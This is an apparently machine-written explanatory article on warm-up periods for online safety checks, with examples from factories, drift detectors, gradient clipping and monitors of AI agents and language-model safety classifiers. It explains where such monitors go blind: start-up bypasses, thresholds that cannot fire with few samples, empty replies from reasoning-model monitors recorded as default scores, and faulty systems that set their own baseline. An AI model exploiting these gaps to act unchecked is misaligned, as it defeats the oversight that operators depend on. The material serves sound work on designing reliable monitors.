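# Online safety checks with too few samples: skipping the check at start-up, the risks, and the alternatives

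## What an online safety check needs, and what a few samples can show

An online safety check is a test that runs while a system operates and can raise an alarm, block an output or stop the system. Factories run these checks on parts coming off a line, network operators run them on traffic to cut off devices that behave abnormally, and companies that deploy language models run them on the filters that screen harmful requests. Many of these checks compare the system's current behavior with a baseline, which is a record of how it behaved when it was working properly, and treat a large difference as a sign of trouble.

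A system that has just been installed, updated or restarted has no such record, or a very short one. Engineers commonly skip the check until a minimum number of samples has arrived, which leaves the system unchecked until then. They can also restrict what the system may do during that time, use a test that is valid from the first sample, or start the check from what they already know about similar systems. The choice depends a good deal on how much a few samples can show, much of which can be worked out with arithmetic.

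### How a check learns what is normal

The simplest check uses a fixed limit. For example, a relief valve opens at a set pressure, and a purchasing program rejects any order above 500 dollars. Such a limit needs no samples, so it works from the first reading. But someone has to choose it beforehand, and for many quantities nobody knows the right value. Choosing a limit is harder still for anomaly detectors, which are programs that score how unusual an observation looks, because their scores have no natural unit. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that practitioners often pick the cut-off by intuition or by looking at plots, and then cannot say how often it will flag normal observations.

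A check that learns its baseline gets the limit from data instead:

1. Collect samples from a period when the system is, as far as anyone knows, behaving normally.
2. Estimate normal behaviour from them. The estimate may be an average and a spread, a sorted list of past scores, or a trained model.
3. Score each new sample by its distance from that estimate.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, and raise an alarm if the score is higher.

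Some checks keep learning after step 4. MathWorks' *Incremental Anomaly Detection Overview*, part of the documentation for the engineering software MATLAB, describes a loop that flags observations above the current threshold, then retrains the model on the incoming data and updates the threshold. Other checks freeze the baseline once they have it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, built one of these for models that label text in chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. It stores the first 100 or 200 classifier scores as the baseline and keeps a sliding window of the same length for the most recent scores. At each step it computes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the baseline and the window (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and raises an alarm when the gap passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong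 ran the check on 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the largest gap in each, and took the 97th percentile of those gaps. The check therefore needs enough data for the baseline, the window and the threshold, and a shortage in any one of them is enough to make it unreliable.

A check can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Too little data can cause either. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) gives an everyday example of false alarms in a system that diagnoses faults in computer services. A harmless nightly batch job triggers incidents on its first few runs because the system has not yet learned that the job is normal. A miss can occur when the first few samples are unusually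 scattered, because the check then estimates too wide a range of normal behaviour and a real fault falls inside it.

### Cold starts and the bypass

A cold start is the state in which a check has too little data for a reliable baseline. The warm-up period is the time or number of samples that engineers set aside to build one. Cold starts occur in the first steps of a training run, with a new deployment or model version, with a new user who has no recorded history, and after a restart that wipes the check's memory.

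The new version is the easiest of these to overlook, because a baseline still exists, but it describes the old system. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for robot arms whose controlling models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each monitor learned from runs of one task and then, without notice, faced another task with a differently trained model. They measured how often a failing run scored higher than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over four robot models, the figure was 0.62 on the original task and 0.536 after a switch. For one of the four it hardly changed, from 0.582 to 0.581, but that monitor was already poor. There were plenty of samples, so a rule that only counts them would have treated the check as ready.

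Cold starts can also recur in a system that never restarts. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions whenever the operating regime changes and resuming them only after retraining on data from the new regime. This avoids many false alarms about a legitimate change, but a machine whose regime changes every week will have a new unchecked period every week.

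The bypass is the rule that lets everything through while the sample count is below a minimum. In code it takes two lines:

```
if sample_count < minimum:
    return "pass"
```

The ordinary comparison comes after these lines, and it too returns "pass" when a score is below the threshold. A program or person reading the result later cannot tell whether the check examined the action. MATLAB's tools do nearly the same thing. According to MathWorks, during the score warm-up period they return every score as "not a number" and every anomaly value as "false". The missing score shows that the action was not checked, but only to somebody who reads the scores. An alarm system that reads only the anomaly value receives the same "false" that a trained model returns when it detects no anomaly. The network monitor in *Closing the Loop* (2026) produces no score until its buffer first fills, so the gap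 is at least visible.

Leong found a similar defect with a different cause. Some operators use reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering, as safety monitors. If the limit on output length is tight, the hidden text uses it up, the reply comes back empty, and the software records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), none of three such models returned a valid score in 100 attempts each. Leong advises treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor. It would also help with a cold start if a check could abstain by answering "not judged", although somebody would still have to decide what the system may do after that answer.

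Published detection rates seldom show how dangerous the start-up gap is. Leong's monitor detected the change in 86.8% of 800 test cells, counting only those in which a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. The change always came at step 500, after the monitor had stopped suppressing alarms at step 200 or 400, depending on the window. The rate therefore measures detection only after warm-up. A fault present from the first step would have become part of the baseline.

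### What thirty clean actions can show

Suppose a language model works as an AI agent on a computer, where it sends messages, edits files and runs commands. After each action, a reviewer labels it harmful or harmless. A sound model does harm in 1% of its actions and a faulty one in 10%. The check uses the reviewer's labels and is skipped for the first 30 actions. We assume for now that the actions are independent and that the reviewer is always right.

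During the bypass, the sound model takes 0.3 harmful actions on average and the faulty model takes 3. The probability that the faulty model takes none is 0.9^30, or 4.2%. So in about 96 of 100 start-ups with a faulty model, at least one harmful action happens while the check returns "pass".

Now suppose that all 30 actions turn out to be harmless. A model with harm rate *p* produces *n* harmless actions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%; at any higher rate, a clean record would be rarer still. Solving for 30 actions:

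(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 clean actions are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 9.5%. For small *p*, this limit is approximately *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is nearly −*p*. This approximation is called the "rule of three", and for 30 actions it gives 10%. People who study drug safety use it constantly, since they face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a certain side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* states the rule with a warning that the absence of an adverse event in a trial does not mean that the drug is free of it.

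The bound of 9.5% is just below the faulty model's 10%, so 30 actions without harm are just enough to rule out that fault (the minimum is 29). They are much weaker evidence that the model is sound. A model that does harm in 5% of its actions, five times the acceptable rate, still has a 21% chance of getting through 30 actions without harm.

Bringing the upper bound down to 1% takes far more clean actions, at least log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, so 299. A model that does harm in exactly 1% of its actions would do about 3 harmful ones in 299, and would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. The sound model of the example would nearly always fail this test, while a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass it about three times in four. A system is therefore likely to pass only if its true harm rate is well below the rate being certified.

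The first 30 actions often include at least one harmful one, so the check needs a rule for how many should raise an alarm. If one is enough, the sound model sets off a false alarm in 26% of start-ups, and the check misses the faulty model in 4.2%. If the rule requires two, false alarms fall to 3.6% but misses rise to 18%. No cut-off gets both below 5% with 30 actions. The smallest fixed number that does is 61, with an alarm at three or more harmful actions, which gives 2.3% false alarms and 4.9% misses. These figures assume that the faulty model acts harmfully ten times as often as the sound one, and a smaller difference would require more data.

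All of these figures depend on how reliably the reviewer notices harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that readers of a study that reports "no adverse effects" ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the reviewer notices only half of the harmful actions, 30 actions without a reported harm put an upper bound of 9.5% on the reported rate and 19% on the true rate.

### Setting a threshold from ranks

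Reviewers' labels come late, so many checks score each action as it happens by how unusual it looks. These checks need a threshold, which conformal calibration can set from the ranks of past scores without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

Suppose the check holds *n* scores from normal actions, the next action is also normal, and the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. Then the new score is the highest with probability 1/(*n* + 1). This is the false-alarm probability if the check raises an alarm only when a score exceeds every past one. If the threshold is the second-highest past score, the probability is 2/(*n* + 1), and so on for lower thresholds. Hennhöfer and colleagues express the same idea as a p-value. They count the past scores at least as high as the new one, add 1, and divide by *n* + 1. The check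 raises an alarm when the p-value is no larger than α, the false-alarm rate the operator has chosen.

The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). For the check to be able to raise an alarm at all, 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most α, and rearranging gives the minimum:

*n* ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 19 past samples, and a rate of 1% takes 99. The threshold formula gives the same minimum. For *n* past scores and a false-alarm rate α, it sets the threshold at the score whose position, counting from the lowest, is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 19 scores and α at 5%, this is the 19th score, the highest. With only 18 scores, the formula still calls for the 19th, so the only threshold that guarantees the rate is infinity, which no score exceeds. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the same condition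 as *n* ≥ (1 − α)/α. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in classification, where a method that must include the true label 95% of the time can do so with fewer than 19 calibration points only by listing every label.

An infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only false alarms and a check that never fires has none. But that check also misses every fault, so deleting the bypass and running the check from the start can still leave early faults undetected. Suppose the agent's operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two lines of code end the bypass at action 30, but a conformal check with 30 scores and a finite threshold cannot guarantee a rate below 1/31, about 3.2%. To meet the 1% target, the threshold must stay infinite until the check has 99 scores. Until then it returns "pass" for every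 action, which has the same effect as a bypass but is not visible in the code.

Jadhav and colleagues faced this limit with their robots. They had 15 runs of the first task and used ten to train the monitor and five to set the alarm. With five past scores, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is one in six, so they could not use the 10% rate from their simulations, which requires at least nine scores. They set the alarm for a 50% rate instead and reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

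A check can fire sooner if it makes more assumptions. For example, an engineer can fit a smooth curve to the past scores. The curve extends beyond the highest score, so it can give arbitrarily small p-values. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe offers this option, but they warn that using it gives up the finite-sample guarantee. When the number of samples is near the minimum, the curve's tail, where the threshold lies, is mostly guesswork.

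Even with the minimum number of scores, a check can exceed its target false-alarm rate, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, and an operator has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the true rate for a single set, which narrows only as *n* grows. With 19 scores and a target of 5%, the true rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 95% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 10%, double the target, is 13.5%.

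An operator may reasonably want the promised false-alarm rate to hold in most calibration sets, not only on average. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, requires it to hold in 95% of them, which takes at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) calibration samples, where α is the false-alarm rate. This is the same formula as for the clean record, with the false-alarm rate in place of the harm rate, so a 1% rate again requires 299 samples.

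| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest samples if the target holds on average | Fewest samples if it holds in 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Deng tested the stricter rule on factory images, using 150 normal samples and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On one set of products, the average false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On another, one split of the data gave 12.3%, which is allowed because the rule may exceed the target in one calibration set out of twenty. The 150 images were too few for a 1% target.

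Both columns count independent samples from the conditions in which the check will later work, and start-up data often fall short of that. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, calibrated an image inspector on four normal pictures of each product, the minimum for a 20% false-alarm rate. When they added noise to the test pictures, the rate on one benchmark was 34.1%. On a second benchmark the inspector erred on the cautious side, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. They then tried to certify a threshold for a product the inspector had never seen, using pictures of other products. The archive held between 72 and 191 usable pictures, but they came from only three or four kinds of product. Because the claim was about new kinds, each kind counted as one sample, and the formula requires 14 kinds even for a 20% rate. None of the 960 configurations they tried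 certified a threshold.

The agent's first 30 actions have the same weakness if they all come from one user and one task. They may show a fair amount about how the model handles that task, but they are closer to one sample than to thirty for predicting how it will behave with the next user.

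## The case for skipping the check until it has enough samples

Engineers who write a bypass generally know that it leaves a gap, but they accept this because they expect nearly every alarm in that period to be false. In the earlier example, a sound model does harm in 1% of the agent's actions and a faulty one in 10%. Suppose that one new model in 100 is faulty, and that the check raises an alarm after any harmful action among the first ten. In 1,000 start-ups, the check will catch 6 or 7 of the 10 faulty models and raise an alarm on about 95 of the 990 sound ones. About 94% of the alarms are false, so the operator investigates roughly 15 sound models for every faulty one.

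After a few weeks of false alarms, an operator may well stop reading them or turn the check off. Turning it off removes all protection from then on, while a bypass removes it only for the first 30 actions. If the check blocks actions, a run of false alarms at the start can also keep the agent from producing the samples that the baseline needs.

The argument is strong if faults in new systems are rare, but much weaker if they are common. If one new model in five is faulty, the same rule gives about 130 true alarms and 77 false ones in 1,000 start-ups, so most alarms are true even after ten actions.

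### How often a small sample sets off a false alarm

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms from five drift detectors. These programs compare incoming data with a reference set and raise an alarm when the distribution seems to have changed. The data came from Adult Income, a standard set of census records with about 30,000 usable rows and 14 columns. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors received a random batch from the same distribution as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated the experiment with five random seeds and with batches of 50 to 500 rows.

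One of the five was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values of a column into bins and compares the share of reference rows in each bin, *e*ᵢ, with the share of new rows, *a*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

A bin that grows from 10% to 15% of the rows adds 0.05 × ln 1.5, or about 0.02. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

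The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative distributions, as in Leong's monitor. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all columns together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new rows from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does well. The table gives the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

| Rows per day | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
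|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 50 rows, PSI raised an alarm every day and the KS test almost never did. Both used equally small samples, but PSI has a fixed threshold of 0.2, which explains much of the difference. When nothing has changed, PSI is roughly Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)² / *e*ᵢ, which averages (*B* − 1)/*n* for *B* bins and *n* new rows if the reference set is much larger. With ten bins and 50 rows, the average is 0.18, so chance alone brings PSI close to the threshold. With 200 rows, the average is only 0.045. The KS test avoids this problem because its threshold falls as the sample grows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm at a gap of about 1.36/√*n*, which is 0.19 for 50 rows and 0.10 for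 200.

This arithmetic explains the daily alarms at 50 rows if an alarm in any of the 14 columns counts. At 100 rows it predicts only about 7 alarm days, but Singh found 29. The other alarm days may come from columns that do not divide into ten equal bins. For example, about nine in ten people in the data were born in the United States, so the other countries fall into bins with few rows. A small batch can leave such a bin empty, which would make the logarithm infinite. Software normally replaces the zero with a tiny share, but the index still jumps.

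An engineer could also give PSI a threshold that depends on sample size. For a 5% false-alarm rate on one evenly binned column, the threshold would be about 16.9/*n*, or 0.34 at 50 rows. That would remove most of the false alarms without waiting, but only a large change would raise an alarm in the first 50 rows. Some of the detectors that raised few false alarms in Singh's tests had this weakness. MMD hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all the drift that Singh added in a separate experiment by shifting the age column. The KS test did better, raising alarms on up to 90% of the drift days.

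The exact counts may be unreliable. They come from one data set, and some are lower than expected. A 5% test that runs once a day should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the KS, MMD and LSDD tests averaged 0.6 or fewer. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many of them, substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without it. The difference between PSI and the other tests is large enough to hold despite these problems. It supports adding a bypass for a statistic with a fixed threshold, such as PSI, but gives little reason to add one to a KS test.

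### What existing tools return during the wait

Some rules do break down without a minimum. In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which watches how often a classifier makes mistakes. After *i* predictions the classifier has an error rate *p*ᵢ, whose standard deviation is *s*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*i*). DDM stores both values from the moment when their sum was lowest, as *p*min and *s*min, and reports a change when

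*p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*min + 3*s*min

If the first prediction is correct, the error rate and its standard deviation are both 0. The threshold is then also 0, so the first mistake looks like a change however good the classifier is.

Nobody may be there to overrule this mistaken alarm. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that, under this method, the software starts training a replacement classifier at a lower warning level and switches to it at the full alarm level. A false alarm after five predictions would thus replace a sound classifier with one trained on almost nothing.

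The Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow sets a default minimum of 30 predictions because a single sample has too much weight early on, according to its documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*. Before the minimum is reached, the function that reports a change returns "false". CapyMOA, another library, has the same default.

Users often keep a library's default minimum number of samples. According to Gitpedia, scikit-multiflow later merged with another project to form the library River. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a study of drift detection, ran River's methods, including DDM, with their default settings on every data stream. It describes these defaults as generally safe across a variety of streams. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but an engineer who copies the same settings into a safety check lets the library's programmers decide how long the system runs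 unchecked.

Snowflake, a commercial data platform, offers a function that forecasts a series, such as daily sales, and flags values outside a predicted range. It needs 12 rows per series for its main algorithm and 60 for non-linear results. With 2 to 11 rows, it still produces forecasts, but each one equals the last value it received.

Snowflake's own example shows that a check can meet the minimum sample count and still perform poorly. The function learns from 14 days of jacket sales, which is enough for the algorithm to run. The shop sold between 2 and about 9 jackets on 13 of those days and 30 on the other. The function then does not flag a day with 20 sales, because its predicted range runs from about −3 to 21, which includes negative sales. Snowflake attributes the poor result to the small amount of data and to the day with 30 sales.

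StarTree's ThirdEye, which monitors business and technical metrics, keeps its detector running during a cold start. It labels any anomaly it finds in that period "ColdStart", and the operator can filter these anomalies out. This is better than returning "pass", because a person who later investigates a fault can still find the early alarms. But the user sets the period as a length of time rather than a number of samples, and one week contains 10,080 samples of a metric that arrives every minute but only 7 of a daily one. The period also starts at the earliest timestamp in the data table, so if an operator installs a new version of the system and keeps the old table, ThirdEye will not treat the new version as a cold start.

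Leong's monitor for language-model safety classifiers waits for twice its window length before it starts checking, because it must fill its baseline and then its window. A variant based on confidence intervals waits for only one window length. These waits at least follow from how the detectors work, though a full window does not make the baseline representative. Leong found that false-alarm rates rose 5.4-fold under mixed production traffic unless the operator recalibrated the detector on similar traffic.

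| Check | Length of the wait | Result during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| DDM in scikit-multiflow | 30 predictions by default | "False", as when there is no change |
| Snowflake | 12 rows per series | Forecast equal to the last value, from 2 rows on |
| StarTree ThirdEye | A time span set by the user | Anomalies with a "ColdStart" label |
| Leong's KS detector | 200 or 400 scores | No alarm |

### A bypass with a safeguard behind it

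Language model training is one of the better cases for bypassing the check. At each training step, the software adjusts the model's weights using a gradient, which estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. An unusually large gradient can throw the weights far off course. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of a model with 540 billion weights in which the error jumped on more than 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers had to return to a saved copy and skip several hundred batches of data.

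Engineers usually prevent this by clipping gradients, which means shrinking any gradient whose length (its norm) exceeds a fixed limit. But normal lengths change during training. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the limit is 1.0 and the average length early in training is 0.8. A gradient of length 1.2 is only slightly unusual at that stage, but clipping shrinks it to 1.0. Later the average falls to 0.2, and clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.9 unchanged although it is more than four times the average.

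ZClip, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, adapts the limit to recent gradients:

1. Keep a running average μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient lengths. With the default setting, each update gives 97% of the weight to the old value and 3% to the new one.
2. For a new gradient of length *g*, compute *z* = (*g* − μ)/σ.
3. If *z* is above 2.5, shrink the gradient to length μ + (2.5²/*z*)σ. Otherwise leave it alone.

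If μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, a gradient of length 0.9 has a *z* of 7, and ZClip shrinks it to about 0.29. ZClip shrinks a longer gradient even closer to the average.

At the first training step, ZClip has no running average to compare the gradient's length with. Kumar and colleagues tried starting from fixed constants, starting the running average immediately, and phasing the method in gradually. They got the most stable training from a short warm-up period, for example 25 steps, in which ZClip records the gradients' lengths without changing the gradients. It then uses the mean and standard deviation of those lengths as starting values.

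Two things reduce the risk of skipping the early checks. First, the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was low at the start. In these experiments it rose steadily over the first 2 billion tokens, which took about 477 steps at 4.2 million tokens per step (2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens). If it started near zero, the rate at step 25 was only about 5% of its maximum, so a bad gradient could do much less harm than at the full rate. Second, the effect of a poor starting estimate fades. After 100 more steps, the warm-up average contributes only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, to the running average.

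Engineers can also return to a saved copy if training goes wrong. When an agent sends messages or deletes files, its actions often can't be undone, and it has no equivalent of the low learning rate unless somebody restricts its permissions. The success of ZClip's 25-step bypass is therefore weak evidence that a 30-action bypass would work for such an agent.

### How long to wait

The main objection to a fixed minimum is that it ignores how noisy the stream is. With DDM's default minimum of 30 predictions, a classifier that errs 30% of the time will almost certainly make several mistakes before the check starts, but one that errs 1% of the time has a 74% chance of making none. If it makes none, *p*min and *s*min are still 0 when the wait ends, and the next mistake sets off the false alarm that the minimum was meant to prevent. A common textbook condition for approximations like DDM's is at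 least five expected mistakes, which takes 17 predictions at an error rate of 30% and 500 at 1%.

One remedy is to require a minimum number of mistakes as well as predictions. *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method*, a page for the R package heimdall, describes a relative of DDM with a default minimum of 30 predictions and 30 mistakes. The wait then depends on the stream's error rate and can be extremely long. At an error rate of 1%, reaching 30 mistakes takes 3,000 predictions on average.

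Defenders of a fixed count can reply that a rule that adapts to noise must first estimate the noise from the same few samples. The standard deviation estimated from 10 normally distributed samples is typically off by about 24%, and from 30 samples by about 13%. A rule that ends the wait as soon as the data look steady will end it earliest on streams that look steady by luck. The check then starts with too narrow a range of normal behaviour and raises false alarms. A fixed count avoids this bias. The operator also knows in advance how long the system will run unchecked and can assign someone to watch it for that time.

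Supporters of skipping the check can also point out that users can change the minimum number of samples. MATLAB's drift detector accepts any whole number of warm-up observations, including zero. An example from the Python library Frouros sets DDM's minimum to the size of a separate warm-up data set, so the detector reaches it before the first test sample arrives. This removes the unchecked period, as long as the warm-up data resemble the data the system will receive in use.

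The reply is a convincing defence of fixed counts in general, but not of a minimum of 30 samples for every check. Someone who knows that a classifier errs about 1% of the time can set the minimum at 500 before start-up, without estimating the noise from the first few samples. When there is no simple formula, simulation can help choose the minimum.

Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, ran such a simulation of a control chart for short factory production runs. The chart tracks the ratio of two measurements, such as the amounts of two ingredients in a food package. It sums upward deviations across inspections and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Setting that limit requires estimates of how much the measurements vary and how closely they move together, which the factory gets from groups of items made under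 normal conditions.

Each production run had 30 inspections, and Tran recorded the length of a run with no alarm as 31. The target was an average run length of 30 when nothing was wrong, so most runs should end without an alarm. For each setting, Tran drew a new set of calibration groups 200 times, with 5 or 10 items per group, and calculated the resulting chart's true average run length each time. With 25 groups, the middle 90% of these averages lay between about 24 and 31. The lower end rose to about 26 with 50 groups and to just under 28 with 100. Tran recommends at least 100 groups where the target has to be met.

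A drop from 30 to 24 is more serious than it looks because of the cut-off at 31. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every inspection, an average of 30 means a false alarm in about 6% of production runs, and an average of 24 means one in about 42%. Even at the lower end for 100 groups, the figure is about 21%. An engineer who calibrates on 25 groups could therefore get several times the intended number of false alarms, and couldn't tell this from those groups alone.

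Tran's result supports the view that small baselines are unreliable, but it also shows that waiting for a larger one is impractical in short runs. A run of 30 inspections ends long before the factory has collected 100 groups. Waiting for even 25 would leave only five inspections with a working check. For runs this short, the factory has to take its baseline from earlier production or use a check that needs less data.

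## The case for restricting the system until the check can judge

An operator can also restrict the system until the check has enough data to judge it. Supporters of this approach treat a shortage of data as a reason to withhold permission. They argue that until the check can distinguish a sound system from a faulty one, it should return "not judged" and a fallback should take over. The fallback may be the previous version of the system, a fixed limit, or a person who approves each action.

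In the earlier example, a sound model does harm in 1% of its actions and a faulty one in 10%. Suppose a person reviews each action before it takes effect, and the operator releases the model from review if the first 29 actions are all harmless. A faulty model passes with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a sound one passes at the first attempt with probability 0.99²⁹, or 75%. If one new model in 100 is faulty, then over 1,000 start-ups the operator would release an average of about 740 sound models and 0.5 faulty ones. If the operator bypassed the check at start-up instead, all ten faulty models would run unchecked for their first 30 actions.

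The drawback is that about 250 sound models stay under review. Letting them try again helps, but it also helps the faulty ones: a faulty model has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A longer trial works better. The 61-action test described earlier, which tolerates two harmful actions, lets through about the same share of faulty models. It takes 32 more reviews per start-up but reduces the number of sound models held back from 250 to about 23.

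### A check that can abstain

Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2024), in *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences*, designed a check that abstains without needing a reviewer for every sample. They object to warm-up periods of fixed length because some streams need much less time than others. They define an anomaly as a score above a chosen quantile of the stream's true distribution, for example the 99th percentile. Nobody knows the true percentile, so the check works with an interval:

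1. From the past scores, compute an interval that is very likely to contain the true percentile. An ordinary confidence interval is valid at one sample size, but this one has to be valid at all of them, which makes it a confidence sequence.
2. If the new score is above the interval, flag it as an anomaly.
3. If it is below the interval, clear it.
4. If it is inside the interval, abstain.

The interval narrows as scores arrive, so the warm-up period has no fixed end. The check simply abstains less and less often.

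If the check is run only once, on 30 scores, the second-highest score is no higher than the true 99th percentile with 96% confidence. The check can therefore clear anything below that score, which covers about 94% of new scores. It can't yet set an upper limit on the 99th percentile, because even the highest of the 30 scores has a 74% chance of lying below it. That chance doesn't fall to 5% until there are 299 scores, and until then the check can return "safe" or "not judged" but never "unsafe". A confidence sequence is wider than this single-look interval, so the method of Sun and colleagues abstains more often at the start.

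### Why a check that never abstains makes mistakes

Sun and colleagues prove that if a check must always answer "safe" or "unsafe", its expected mistakes over *T* scores grow at least in proportion to √*T*, even if the distribution never changes. Their proof uses two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean of 0 and the other with a mean of 1/√*T*. The average of *T* scores also has a standard deviation of 1/√*T*, so the gap between the two means is no larger than the average's ordinary chance variation. Even with all *T* scores, the best test that treats both curves alike picks the wrong one 31% of the time.

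The 99th percentiles of the two curves are also 1/√*T* apart. A check that picks the wrong curve misjudges every score between these percentiles. The share of scores in that range is proportional to 1/√*T*, so among *T* scores their number is proportional to √*T*.

The mistakes in this example are few. With 10,000 scores, the means are 0.01 apart, and only about 2.7 scores fall between the two percentiles, compared with about 100 true anomalies. With a million scores, about 27 fall between them. The theorem shows that a check that never abstains cannot keep its mistakes below a fixed number forever, but it doesn't show that such a check is bad.

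With abstention, Sun and colleagues' method makes no mistakes with high probability, and it abstains about √*T* times in *T* scores, ignoring logarithmic factors. It avoids mistakes because, as long as the interval contains the true percentile, any score outside the interval is on the side of the percentile where it appears to be. The number of abstentions depends on the interval's width. After *t* scores, the chance that the next one falls inside is roughly proportional to 1/√*t*, and these chances add up to a multiple of √*T*.

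Abstaining thus replaces a growing number of mistakes with a growing number of unanswered cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention* studies a related problem, in which an adversary inserts examples into the stream. In that problem, abstaining on an ordinary example counts as an error, and √*T* is again a lower bound on the total error when the distribution is unknown.

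### How many cases remain unjudged

Sun and colleagues tested their method on artificial streams of 2,000 scores, using the 99th percentile. When the distribution stayed the same, the method made no mistakes and abstained on 12.1% of the scores, or about 242 per stream. A method that never abstained made 3.9 mistakes on average. The operator would have to handle about 62 unjudged scores for each mistake avoided, which may be worthwhile when a mistake means a leaked customer database but hardly when it means a wasted ticket.

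The results were much better on streams whose distribution changed several times, where the method made 5.2 mistakes and three competing methods made between 195 and 225. But it abstained on 32.7% of the scores, and some of the gain probably came from another part of the method, which detects changes and discards the old scores. The guarantees require independent scores and abrupt changes that are far apart, so they do not cover gradual drift. Li and Gautam (2025), in *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection*, also propose thresholds for data whose statistical properties shift over time.

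One test used scores from two large cloud services. On the first service, the new method flagged 0.008% of 92 million scores, raising about 7,000 alarms. DSpot, an established thresholding method, flagged 2.9%, or about 2.7 million. But the new method also left 13.6% of the scores unjudged, more than 12 million, which is too many for any company to have people review. Adding older data from other streams reduced that share to 11.2%. A much simpler rule, which used the highest score in an initial sample as a permanent threshold, flagged 0.02% and left only about 1.2% unjudged. The comparison doesn't show how many alarms were correct, so it is hard to say which method an operator should prefer.

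Start-up checks have a more serious limitation. The threshold is a percentile of the stream's own scores, so a system that is faulty from the beginning helps to set it. If a faulty agent does harm in 10% of its actions and these get the highest scores, the 99th percentile lies among the harmful actions. The check will flag a tenth of them and, once it has enough data, clear nearly all the rest. These decisions count as correct under the check's own definition. To catch this kind of fault, the operator needs labels from reviewers or a baseline from another system.

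*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a check that scores infrared images of the receiver at the top of a solar tower. The check treats scores below a lower threshold as normal and scores above an upper threshold as anomalous, and refers those in between to an expert. The software tries many pairs of thresholds on labelled images and keeps only pairs for which it can show, with a stated confidence, that the error rate is below the operator's limit.

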